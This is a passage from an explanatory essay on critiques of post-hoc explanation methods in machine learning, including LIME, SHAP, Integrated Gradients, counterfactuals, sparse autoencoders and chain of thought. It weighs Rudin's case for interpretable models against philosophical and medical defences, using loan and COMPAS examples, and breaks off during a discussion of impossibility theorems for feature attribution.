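# Critiques of post-hoc explanation in machine learning and whether they still apply

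## Post-hoc explanations and interpretable models

A post-hoc explanation is an account of how a trained machine-learning model behaves, produced by a separate method. People ask for one when the model is a black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) points out that a model can be a black box because its function is too complicated for a person to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. The alternative is to replace the black box with an inherently interpretable model, whose designers constrain its form (to a few rules, for instance) so that people can read how it reaches its prediction.

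Since about 2016, critics have complained that post-hoc explanations often misdescribe the model, change for no good reason, or don't help the people who receive them. Rudin argued for abandoning them in high-stakes decisions. Much of this criticism addressed methods published between 2013 and 2017, and it is not obvious how much of it applies to the methods researchers now use on language models.

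The boundary between the two approaches is also less clear than the definitions suggest. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) separated transparency (how a model works) from post-hoc explanation (what else we can learn from it), but he did not assume that simple-looking models are transparent. A deep enough decision tree, or a linear model with enough inputs, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

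### One refused loan

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications between 0 and 1, and the bank lends above 0.5. An applicant earns £30,000, has a high debt ratio, has missed one payment and has held her accounts for seven years. The average application scores 0.60. Hers scores 0.35, and the bank refuses. Four kinds of explanation would put the refusal to her in quite different ways (the scores are invented for illustration):

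| Kind of explanation | What the applicant would read |
|---|---|
| Local surrogate (LIME) | For applications close to yours, the score is roughly a weighted sum, in which an income below £35,000 counts −0.22 and a debt ratio above 40% counts −0.09. |
| Feature attribution (SHAP) | The average score is 0.60. Your income took off 0.20, your debt ratio 0.10 and your missed payment 0.03. The age of your accounts added 0.08. That makes 0.35. |
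| Counterfactual | If your income had been £45,000 and everything else the same, the bank would have lent you the money. |
| A rule that is itself the model | More than two missed payments: refuse. Otherwise, income below £40,000 and debt ratio above 40%: refuse. Otherwise: lend. |

LIME, SHAP and the counterfactual all describe a model that stays in use without its internal workings being examined. The rule list replaces that model with a different one that also refuses the applicant. It needs no separate explanation, because following the rules is the computation. Such models exist outside toy examples. Rudin gives a list of three rules, using only age, sex and number of past offences, that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. Lipton notes that the credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression (a weighted sum passed through a fixed curve)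 and gives interpretability as a reason.

### LIME: a simple model fitted near one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. They bet that a function too tangled to describe everywhere may still look close to a straight line in the neighbourhood of one input. The procedure has five steps:

1. Describe the input as a list of yes-or-no components that a person can understand: the words in a text, the patches of an image, or statements such as "income below £35,000".
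2. Create many variants, 5,000 for example, by switching off random subsets of the components.
3. Run the black box on every variant and record its output.
4. Weight each variant by how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with at most $K$ components to these weighted outputs, and show its weights to the user.

In symbols, LIME chooses from a class $G$ of simple models

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

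Here $f$ is the black box, $z$ is a variant in its original form, and $z'$ is the same variant as a binary vector. $D$ is a distance, $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity and is infinite when $g$ uses more than $K$ components. The method uses only the black box's outputs, so it works on any model.

A good example of LIME's usefulness is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. Its 94% accuracy on held-out posts gave no sign of a problem, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

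Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged two cases where they expected the method to fail. If the black box is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The components used in the explanation may also be unable to express what the model responds to. For example, no set of image patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

### SHAP: numbers that add up

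Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took an idea from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among the players who jointly produced it. In SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) the players are the input features and the payoff is the prediction. Let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ have their actual values and the rest vary over a baseline, the reference distribution of inputs. With $F$ the set of all features, feature $i$ receives

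$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the change in the model's expected output when that feature is revealed, averaged over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time.

Take $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, with two independent fair bits as the baseline. With nothing revealed, the product is 1 in one case out of four, so $v(\varnothing)=0.25$. Revealing $x_1=1$ leaves $x_2$ to chance, so $v(\{1\})=0.5$, and by symmetry $v(\{2\})=0.5$. With both revealed the output is 1. If $x_1$ comes first it moves the expectation by 0.25, and if it comes second it moves it by 0.5. Hence

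$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(0.5-0.25)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0.375,$$

and $\phi_2$ is the same. The two sum to 0.75, which is the prediction minus the average prediction, $1-0.25$.

The completeness axiom requires attributions to add up in this way, and later work showed that this requirement limits what they can reveal. Lundberg and Lee combined it with two other conditions. An absent feature must get zero attribution, and a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes to rely on it at least as much as before. Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy all three conditions.

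The exact sum runs over all subsets of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature added. Lundberg and Lee therefore estimate the values with a regression like LIME's, but replace the neighbourhood weights with ones they derived. Their estimators can also assume that features are independent. This assumption holds for the two fair bits but is doubtful for an applicant's income and debt ratio.

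### Gradients, Integrated Gradients and saliency maps

Neural networks allow a more direct approach, because one can differentiate them. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took an image $I_0$ and the network's score $S_c$ for a class $c$ and computed

$$w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0},\qquad M_{ij}=\max_k\,|w_{ijk}|.$$

For each pixel $(i,j)$ and colour channel $k$, the gradient $w$ measures how fast the score would change if the pixel's value in that channel changed slightly. Computing it takes a single backward pass through the network. To get a saliency map, Simonyan and colleagues took the gradient's largest absolute value across the channels and drew it as the pixel's brightness.

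The weakness is that a function can be flat at the input and still have climbed a long way to get there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit for an output it wholly determines. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

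$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

With $x'=0$ and $x=2$, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the attribution is $2\times0.5=1$, which equals the full change in output. Integrated Gradients attributions always sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, which is completeness again, with one baseline input instead of an average.

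For images, the usual baseline is a black picture. The result is a signed number for each input value. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses both common ways of drawing these numbers. One rescales them to between −1 and 1 and plots their absolute values. The other keeps the signs and shows positive and negative contributions in different colours. Neither picture shows that the numbers have a meaningful sum.

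These definitions give different answers for the product $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$. The gradient is 1 for each feature, Integrated Gradients from the baseline $(0,0)$ give 0.5 each, and SHAP with the fair bits gave 0.375 each. All three are calculated correctly, but the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while the other two compare the input with different starting points. Methods can disagree even when they share a baseline. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley method splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is "somewhat subjective".

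### Counterfactual explanations

The two incomes in the loan example, £30,000 and £45,000, come from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted explanations that a person could act on or contest without understanding the model at all. A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction. To find one, they hold the model fixed and search for an input $x'$ that reaches the desired output $y'$ while staying close to the original $x$:

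$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_\lambda\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x'),\qquad d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}.$$

$\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature $k$ typically varies. Scaling by it makes a change of £1,000 comparable to a change of one missed payment. Adding up absolute differences also favours solutions that alter only a few features, which are easier to explain to someone.

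The choice of distance strongly affects which counterfactuals a search finds. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then searched for changes that would move each student's predicted grade to the average. With a plain squared distance, the search returned values such as 0.3 for race, which the data record only as 0 or 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the counterfactual for every black student they list changed the student's race to white. This is evidence that the network's output depends on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the many ways to change the outcome.

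### Sparse autoencoders and other mechanistic methods

LIME and SHAP treat the model as a sealed unit. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the computations inside a trained neural network. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, its activations, and a single one of these numbers often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list in a form people may find easier to read. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives it in two lines, for an activation vector $h$:

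$$z=f(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=g(W_d z+b_d).$$

In these equations $f$ and $g$ are simple fixed functions, and training sets the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. The code $z$ has many more entries than $h$, but training pushes nearly all of them to zero on any input while keeping the reconstruction $\hat h$ close to $h$. Researchers hope that each active entry stands for one concept. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defines an interpretable feature as one whose values track the presence or absence of a single concept. To find out which concept an entry stands for, researchers look at the texts that activate it most, or change its value and watch what the model does. In other mechanistic work, researchers look for circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out one step of a computation.

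Research on sparse autoencoders has much broader goals than explaining single predictions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) presents the method as a step towards a complete list of a model's features, which could in principle guarantee that the model will not behave dangerously. The method is still post-hoc, because researchers train the autoencoder with the language model frozen. Like LIME's linear fit, the autoencoder's reconstruction is an approximation, but it approximates the model's activations rather than its outputs. The name someone then gives a feature is a separate claim that can be wrong even where the reconstruction is good.

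*Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by Rudin, classifies sparse autoencoders and mechanistic analysis as post-hoc methods, along with LIME and SHAP. The paper criticizes methods presented as useful to someone and largely exempts work on model internals that aims only at scientific understanding.

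### Chain of thought

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. It became popular because models get more questions right when they write out their steps. The text also looks like an explanation, and the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists it as one.

It is debatable whether a chain of thought is post-hoc. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, and the text so far is part of the input for what comes next. The reasoning can therefore influence the answer, whereas LIME's weights never influence a loan score. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares a chain of thought to a person thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the thinking. On a strict reading of "separate from the model", a chain of thought is not post-hoc, but a justification that a user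 requests after the answer is, because it comes too late to affect that answer.

Moshkovitz and colleagues nevertheless count chain of thought as post-hoc, and there is a case for doing so. The text explains the answer only to the extent that the answer depended on it, and it leaves out a great deal of computation that the model does between words. Chain of thought is best treated as a borderline case that experiments have to settle for each model.

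### Faithful, plausible, and true of the world

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), by Jacovi and Goldberg, argues that the two must be kept separate because an explanation can have either without the other. If the bank's model relied on the applicant's postcode, a letter citing her income would be plausible but unfaithful. If it relied on the day of the week she applied, a letter saying so would be faithful, but she probably wouldn't believe it.

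Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote. It learns to sound like a person giving reasons, but nothing in its training connects those reasons to the model's decision. The same concern applies to language models that explain their own answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) reports evidence that people often find such explanations persuasive even when the model's answer is wrong.

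Researchers can easily measure an explanation's plausibility by asking people, but its faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has a readable record of the model's true computation to check against. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes tests of faithfulness as proxies whose results can differ across tasks and models, and calls this an open validation problem. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a failure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation may omit an influence on the answer without misreporting the rest, and that researchers should call such an explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful.

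A faithful explanation of a model can still mislead anyone who takes it for a statement about the world. Lipton describes a model, built by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for others. The pattern was real in the data, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. An explanation that asthma lowers the predicted risk would be accurate, but it would be dangerous to conclude that patients with asthma need less care.

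Credit scores have a milder version of the problem. An applicant can improve her debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit and spending as before, which raises her score without changing her ability to repay.

### The critiques in order of date

Lipton published the first of these critiques in 2016. Wachter et al. criticised local surrogates in 2017. By 2018 Ghorbani et al. and Kindermans et al. had criticised saliency methods, and Adebayo et al. and Rudin published their critiques that year. Jacovi and Goldberg, Slack et al., Kaur et al., and Bhatt et al. followed in 2020, and Lin et al. in 2021.

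Turpin and colleagues and Lanham and colleagues published papers on the written reasoning of language models in 2023, and Chen and colleagues followed in 2025. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* is dated 2026 but circulated earlier, and a reply, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, appeared in December 2025. The most recent papers, both from 2026, are Moshkovitz and colleagues' and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*.

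## The argument for replacing explained black boxes

Rudin restricted her argument to high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical treatment, and to troubleshooting models. She did not object to black boxes as research tools. An analyst might train one to find out how accurate predictions can get before building the model that people will use.

She also used "explanation" to mean a surrogate, a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of a black box's behaviour. LIME fits this definition well. She dealt separately with counterfactual explanations, which don't fit it. Much of the later dispute is about how far her conclusions apply beyond surrogates.

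### Rudin's five objections

Rudin calls it a myth that black boxes predict better, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as age or the number of missed payments. She also thinks that comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset overlooks how analysts arrive at good models. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. But because the team could understand the models, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated, and correcting these improved performance significantly.

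Rudin's second objection is that explanations are unfaithful to the black box. She argues that they "must be wrong" as a matter of logic, because an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be the same model and would make the black box unnecessary. Any explanation that leaves the black box in use is therefore an imperfect copy. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the surrogate nor the black box.

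Explanations can also leave out too much to make sense. Rudin shows one photograph with two saliency maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same. They show which pixels matter but not how the network uses them. She adds that researchers tend to print only the map for the correct label, so readers don't see the similarity that would make them doubt the explanation.

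Her remaining objections draw on COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so a judge has to combine the score with that seriousness. Judges can't easily tell how much to adjust the score without seeing its formula, and Rudin suspects that many don't know it leaves out the seriousness of the charge.

COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs, which people enter by hand. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error on a form is

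$$1-0.99^{130}\approx 0.73.$$

A rule with three inputs would have an error on about 3% of forms. Adding an explanation doesn't remove these errors, and anyone looking for a fault then has two models to check instead of one.

The complaints about outside information and typing errors would apply equally to a black box that came with no explanation. Typing errors aren't specific to black boxes either, because people would make as many when filling in a published scorecard with 130 entries. Rudin notes that COMPAS would count as interpretable if its owner published it. Her case against explanations themselves therefore rests mostly on their unfaithfulness and missing detail.

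### A surrogate that blames race

Rudin's best example of an unfaithful explanation is a 2016 analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which accused COMPAS of racial bias. As Rudin describes it, ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history.

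An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a score is the square of a person's number of prior offences and nothing else. The records contain people from two groups. Everyone in group A has one prior offence, and everyone in group B has either none or two. An analyst who can't see the formula fits a linear surrogate with a term for group membership:

| Person | Actual score: priors squared | Surrogate: 2 × priors − 1, plus 1 for group B |
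|---|---|---|
| Group A, 1 prior | 1 | 1 |
| Group B, no priors | 0 | 0 |
| Group B, 2 priors | 4 | 4 |
| Group A, 2 priors (nobody in the records) | 4 | 3 |

The surrogate matches every score on record, and it subtracts one point from anyone in group B. But the real score never uses group membership. The surrogate needs the group term only because it is fitting a linear formula to a curve.

This makes the race example a stronger argument than the claim that explanations must be wrong. That claim is about imperfect copies, but in this example the copy matches the original model on all the available data and the explanation is still false. An analyst who measured only how often the two models agree would miss the error.

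Rudin argues only that ProPublica's linear model could not establish which features COMPAS uses, not that COMPAS is fair. A score can disadvantage black defendants without using race as an input if the inputs it does use differ between groups.

### Two proposals for policy

Rudin proposed two rules. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performed equally well, and selling a black box anyway might count as false advertising. The weaker one would require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The organisation would at least have to try those methods, and outsiders could judge whether the gain in accuracy justifies the opacity.

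Rudin wanted regulation because she doubted that companies would switch to interpretable models voluntarily. The three-rule list is about as accurate as COMPAS, but it's hard to charge a fee per prediction for three lines of text. The company also doesn't suffer when a mistake in a form lengthens someone's time in prison. Rudin suggested paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and then releasing it to the public.

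She answers the objection that people will game a published model by arguing that a good score should leave nothing to game, so that the only way to raise a credit score is to become more creditworthy. By that standard, credit scores that people can raise by asking for a higher credit limit are badly designed. She also concedes that a mandate applied too broadly could drive companies away from areas where machine learning might do some good.

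The stricter rule applies only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Rudin expects this to be common, because many different models often fit a dataset almost equally well (the Rashomon set) and some of them are likely to be simple. The rule also requires someone to decide which models count as interpretable, and Lipton had already explained why that is difficult.

Lipton found that people ask for interpretability for at least five reasons: to trust a model, to learn about causes, to know whether the model will work in new conditions, to get useful information from it, and to check that it is fair. A model can serve one of these aims and fail another. Transparency can also mean several things: that a person can step through the whole calculation, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that training is proven to always reach the same solution. A linear model with hundreds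 of heavily engineered inputs has only the last of these properties.

Lipton also warns that readable weights can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and infancy, so someone could read the weight correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

Rudin agrees that no general definition of interpretability exists, and she wants each field to set its own constraints. This works well enough for a researcher who knows what the model is for, but less well in a mandate, because a company could call a 200-term formula interpretable and a regulator would have no agreed standard for rejecting that claim.

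### Must an explanation be wrong?

Let $f$ be the black box and $g$ a surrogate that people can read. If $g(x)=f(x)$ for every input $x$, anyone could use $g$ instead of $f$. So if no readable replacement for $f$ exists, $g$ must differ from $f$ somewhere. This argument is valid and applies to any simple surrogate meant to represent the whole model.

This argument doesn't apply to a surrogate that is meant to match the model in only one region. The function $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$ is again an example, because it levels off at 1. The statement "for any $x$ above 1, the output is 1" describes that region perfectly, though it can't replace $f$ because it gives no output for smaller inputs. LIME's linear fit is also meant to describe the model only locally. The fit may be poor, and then the explanation is wrong, but that depends on the model and the input and doesn't follow from logic alone.

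The refused loan applicant's counterfactual explanation is an even clearer case. Running the model once with her income set to £45,000 would show whether she would have got the loan. If she would have, the explanation is entirely true, even though no bank could use it to decide anyone else's application.

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) generalizes this point by treating explanations as statistics of functions. A town's average income is a fact about the town, even though no one could work out each resident's income from it. Similarly, the Shapley value of 0.375 for each input of $x_1x_2$ is an exact fact about that function and its baseline, but many other functions share it.

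Rudin comes close to accepting that an incomplete explanation can be useful. She writes that many so-called explanations are useful summaries of predictions, and her "easy fix" is to call them "summary statistics" or "trends". She also discusses a neural network for X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of equipment rather than the patient's condition. In her view, even an explained black box would have revealed this problem.

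Her remaining objection is that people don't read these numbers as statistics. An applicant who reads "your income took off 0.20" in a letter may reasonably expect to get the 0.20 back by earning more. That inference is wrong even though the number is correct, because the Shapley value compares the applicant with other applicants, not with the same applicant on a higher income. Calling the number a summary statistic might help, but the applicant would still have no reason for the refusal.

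The 90% argument is also weaker than it looks, because anyone who can run both models on an applicant can check whether their outputs match and discard the surrogate if they don't. But as the invented score shows, matching outputs don't establish that the surrogate gives the right reasons.

### Explanations as idealised models

Philosophers have made a more ambitious reply, which is that an explanation can be false in places and still help people understand the model. The critics they are answering include Babic and colleagues, who in 2021 called post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" that leaves people with "ersatz understanding". Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, reconstructs the charge as an argument with three premises:

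1. An explanation doesn't compute the same function as the black box.
2. It represents the black box imperfectly.
3. Anything with both of these faults probably doesn't provide much understanding.

Fleisher grants the first two and rejects the third, because it would also count against much of science. The ideal gas law treats molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up negligible space and don't attract one another. No such molecules exist, but students still learn something about gases from the law. One model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions are far from true, but they help biologists isolate how sharing benefits the bats over time.

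Scientists call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. Fleisher argues that LIME's falsehoods are of the same sort and bring the same benefits. A linear model is simple enough to follow. A weight of zero means that a feature makes no important difference. LIME also considers only small changes, which are the ones an applicant might be able to make. When LIME greys out the animal in a photograph and leaves the snow, a developer learns that a supposed wolf detector is relying on snow, even though the detector isn't linear.

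This answers the claim that post-hoc explanations can never provide understanding, but it doesn't show how to tell a good idealisation from a bad one. Sullivan (2024) takes up that problem in *SIDEs*. Sullivan agrees that science has never required strict truth, but *SIDEs* describes a simplification that failed. In a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, the national health institute saved computation by treating nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The institute later dropped the simplification because it attributed too much of the pollution to farms. The gas law and the nitrogen model both contain falsehoods, so falsehood alone can't be what makes an idealisation bad.

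The surrogate for the invented score is badly misleading, even though it has the outward signs of a good idealisation. It is simple, ignores most of what one could know about a person, and matches every record. But on Fleisher's own account, an explanation conveys causal patterns, meaning what would happen to the output if someone changed an input. The surrogate gets that wrong, because moving a person from group A to group B does not change the real score.

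The way to test an explanation is to change the input and see whether the model responds as the explanation predicts. LIME has an advantage over ProPublica's linear model here because it runs the black box on altered inputs, whereas outsiders had only the scores COMPAS had already produced.

The analogy with physics also has a gap, because physicists know fairly well when the gas law breaks down, while someone who applies LIME to a new model usually doesn't know how far to trust its straight-line approximation. Fleisher defends the research programme rather than any particular explanation sent to a loan applicant. He admits that explanation methods often disagree, that some are easy to manipulate, and that successful uses may be rare at present.

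### Testing instead of explaining

One could also deny that high-stakes decisions need an explanation at all. Grote discusses this position, called reliabilism, in *The Allure of Simplicity* as an alternative to both post-hoc explanation and interpretable design. On this view, users should rely on a medical system if careful testing has shown that it works.

Medicine has many precedents for using treatments that nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. A convincing explanation can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a plausible theory held that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, and it took clinical trials to show that the theory was wrong. If explanations are so unreliable even when experts believe them, choosing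 a less accurate system because it is easier to explain, a preference some authors have called a "lethal prejudice", puts patients at risk for a doubtful benefit.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that this preference gives designers a reason to provide one. A system that performs well in testing does not help patients if doctors don't use it.

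Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) helps to show what testing can and can't replace. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) credits her with identifying three worries about opaque systems. A clinician may lack justification for accepting the output, may be unable to detect bias or spurious reasoning, and may have no rational way to resolve a disagreement with the system. A record of accuracy provides much of the justification, and comparing error rates between groups of patients can uncover some forms of bias. Testing helps less with disagreement. If a system is right 95% of the time and a doctor thinks this case belongs to the other 5%, the system's accuracy doesn't settle which of them is right.

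Testing also supports narrower conclusions than reliabilists might like. The X-ray network that relied on the word "portable" could score well in one hospital and fail in another that labels its images differently. More trials would eventually expose the failure, but someone who could understand how the model works might predict it beforehand.

The argument from accuracy doesn't directly rebut Rudin's position either, because it depends on the black box predicting better. Her stricter rule applies only where an interpretable model is just as accurate, so patients lose nothing when that model is chosen.

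### A defence in terms of use

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring respond to the phrase "must be wrong". They accept that post-hoc explanations don't replicate a system's reasoning but deny that explanations have to. They point out that people rely on human experts all the time, even though an expert's stated reasons often don't match the process that produced the judgement. In their view, an explanation is worth having if it helps clinicians predict what the system will do, notice its mistakes, or justify their own decisions. Clinicians can also combine it with other information, such as how the developers tested the system and where it tends to fail.

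The comparison with human experts can both support and undermine the case for post-hoc explanation. Lipton, who also made the comparison, warned that admissions officers and employers have justified decisions by citing virtues like "leadership" and "originality", which often disguised racial or sexual discrimination. People can find such accounts useful and satisfying precisely because they hide the real reason.

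This defence is more persuasive where it avoids a general verdict on explanations. Hatherley and colleagues deny that the black-box problem is one problem with one solution. They cite an experiment in which radiologists benefited from saliency maps, but acknowledge others in which explanations made joint decisions worse. If they are right, the value of an explanation has to be established for each method, user and task.

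But even many successful experiments would not refute Rudin's main proposal, because a typical experiment compares people who have a black box and an explanation with people who have only the black box. Rudin wanted to compare the explained black box with an interpretable model that does the same job. An explanation can help people use a black box even when an interpretable model would serve them much better.

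### The argument applied to language models

Language models often can't be compared with an interpretable alternative. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) argues that Rudin wrote when people could still choose between an interpretable model and a black box, and that "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree."

Rudin makes much the same point in a paper with Moshkovitz and colleagues. They still prefer interpretable models "when feasible", but they say that many modern models, including language models and other foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks), have no known interpretable form, and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for understanding them.

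This is consistent with her policy proposals, which never prohibited a black box that had no interpretable rival, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that explanations must be wrong. The 2026 paper says that an explanation may be "correct yet too coarse" to be useful. In most cases, it requires an explanation to be verifiably consistent with either the model or the specific property of the model's behaviour being explained. A true statement about one property can meet that requirement without replicating the whole model.

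Leonelli's remark about decision trees also needs a qualification. Nothing simple can replace a language model at everything it does, but a bank that uses one to approve loans needs it for only one task, which a short rule list may do equally well. Rudin's stricter rule applies to the loan decision, so the bank would have to compare the rule list with the language model, even though no interpretable chatbot exists.

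Leonelli proposes a division of labour along these lines. A language model would read an applicant's documents and extract facts such as income, residency and employment status. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables connected by explicit probabilities, would check the facts for consistency and work out whether the applicant is eligible for a benefit. If the facts conflicted, the network would send a question back to the language model. Anyone who disputed the outcome could point to a particular variable or connection. The design has not yet been tested, and Leonelli describes the translation from text to variables as unsolved. If the language model misread a payslip, the transparent network would reason from a false income, and the applicant would have to find the mistake in the opaque language model.

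Some of Rudin's objections apply to newer explanation methods more easily than others. Her objection from the husky and flute example applies to sparse autoencoders with little change. Learning that a feature for "medical advice" is active may show that the model represents the concept, but it doesn't show what the model does with it. The autoencoder is also a second network for troubleshooters to check, and it may itself be at fault. Her objection about outside information applies less directly to language models. A judge can't add the seriousness of a crime to COMPAS but can type it into a language model's prompt, although the judge still won't know how much weight it received.

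Two papers from 2026 go further and argue that the defects of post-hoc explanation are structural, so better methods won't fix them. Leonelli argues this about instability, in which nearly identical inputs can get very different explanations. He attributes it to approximating a complex function with a simpler one.

That can't be the whole cause, because exact methods are unstable too. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, the gradient, which is computed without a surrogate, gives all the credit to $x_1$ at $(1,\,1.01)$ and all of it to $x_2$ at $(1.01,\,1)$, although the output is 1 both times. The explanation jumps because the function switches from one input to the other, and a steadier explanation would hide the switch. Instability is still a serious problem for an applicant who wants to contest a decision, but it isn't always evidence that an explanation is unfaithful.

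The other structural claim is about fairness. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, say that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying procedural fairness, which requires a model to judge people by the same criteria whatever group they belong to. They argue that, without assumptions about causes, observational data can't show whether a model does this.

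The invented score illustrates the difficulty. Its records fit both a formula that ignores the group and one that penalises group B, so analysing the records can't show which one the model uses. Running the model for someone in group A with two priors would show this, because one formula gives 4 and the other gives 3. But such queries can't reveal facts about the world outside the model, such as whether prior offences reflect heavier policing of one group.

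This result is stronger than Leonelli's but more limited. Popoola and Sheppard derive the barrier for methods that don't examine the model's internals, but they state their conclusion for post-hoc methods in general. The derivation doesn't cover mechanistic methods. Also, a method that can't certify that a model is fair can still detect an unfair one. For example, if changing only an applicant's race changes the decision, that single counterfactual shows that the model uses race.

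## Mathematical limits on what an explanation can reveal

The two formulas for the invented score matched every record but disagreed about what would happen if someone moved to the other group. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have a similar problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two models can receive exactly the same attribution from either method yet respond in opposite ways when a feature changes. Both methods have access to the model this time, but they lose the information when they reduce its behaviour to one number per feature.

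### The user's question as a hypothesis test

An applicant who reads an attribution probably wants to know something like "would a slightly higher income raise my score?" Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a hypothesis test. Let $\mathcal F_0$ be the set of models for which the answer is yes, and $\mathcal F_1$ a set for which it is no. The user sees only the attribution $\Phi(f)$ and applies some rule $h$, which gives the probability that she rejects "yes". Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

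$$\mathrm{Spec}(h)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_0}\bigl[1-h(\Phi(f))\bigr],\qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_1}h(\Phi(f)).$$

Specificity is the chance that she keeps "yes" when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance that she rejects it when it is false. Because of the infimum, the worst model in each set determines the result, so a rule that works for nearly every model but fails completely for one scores zero.

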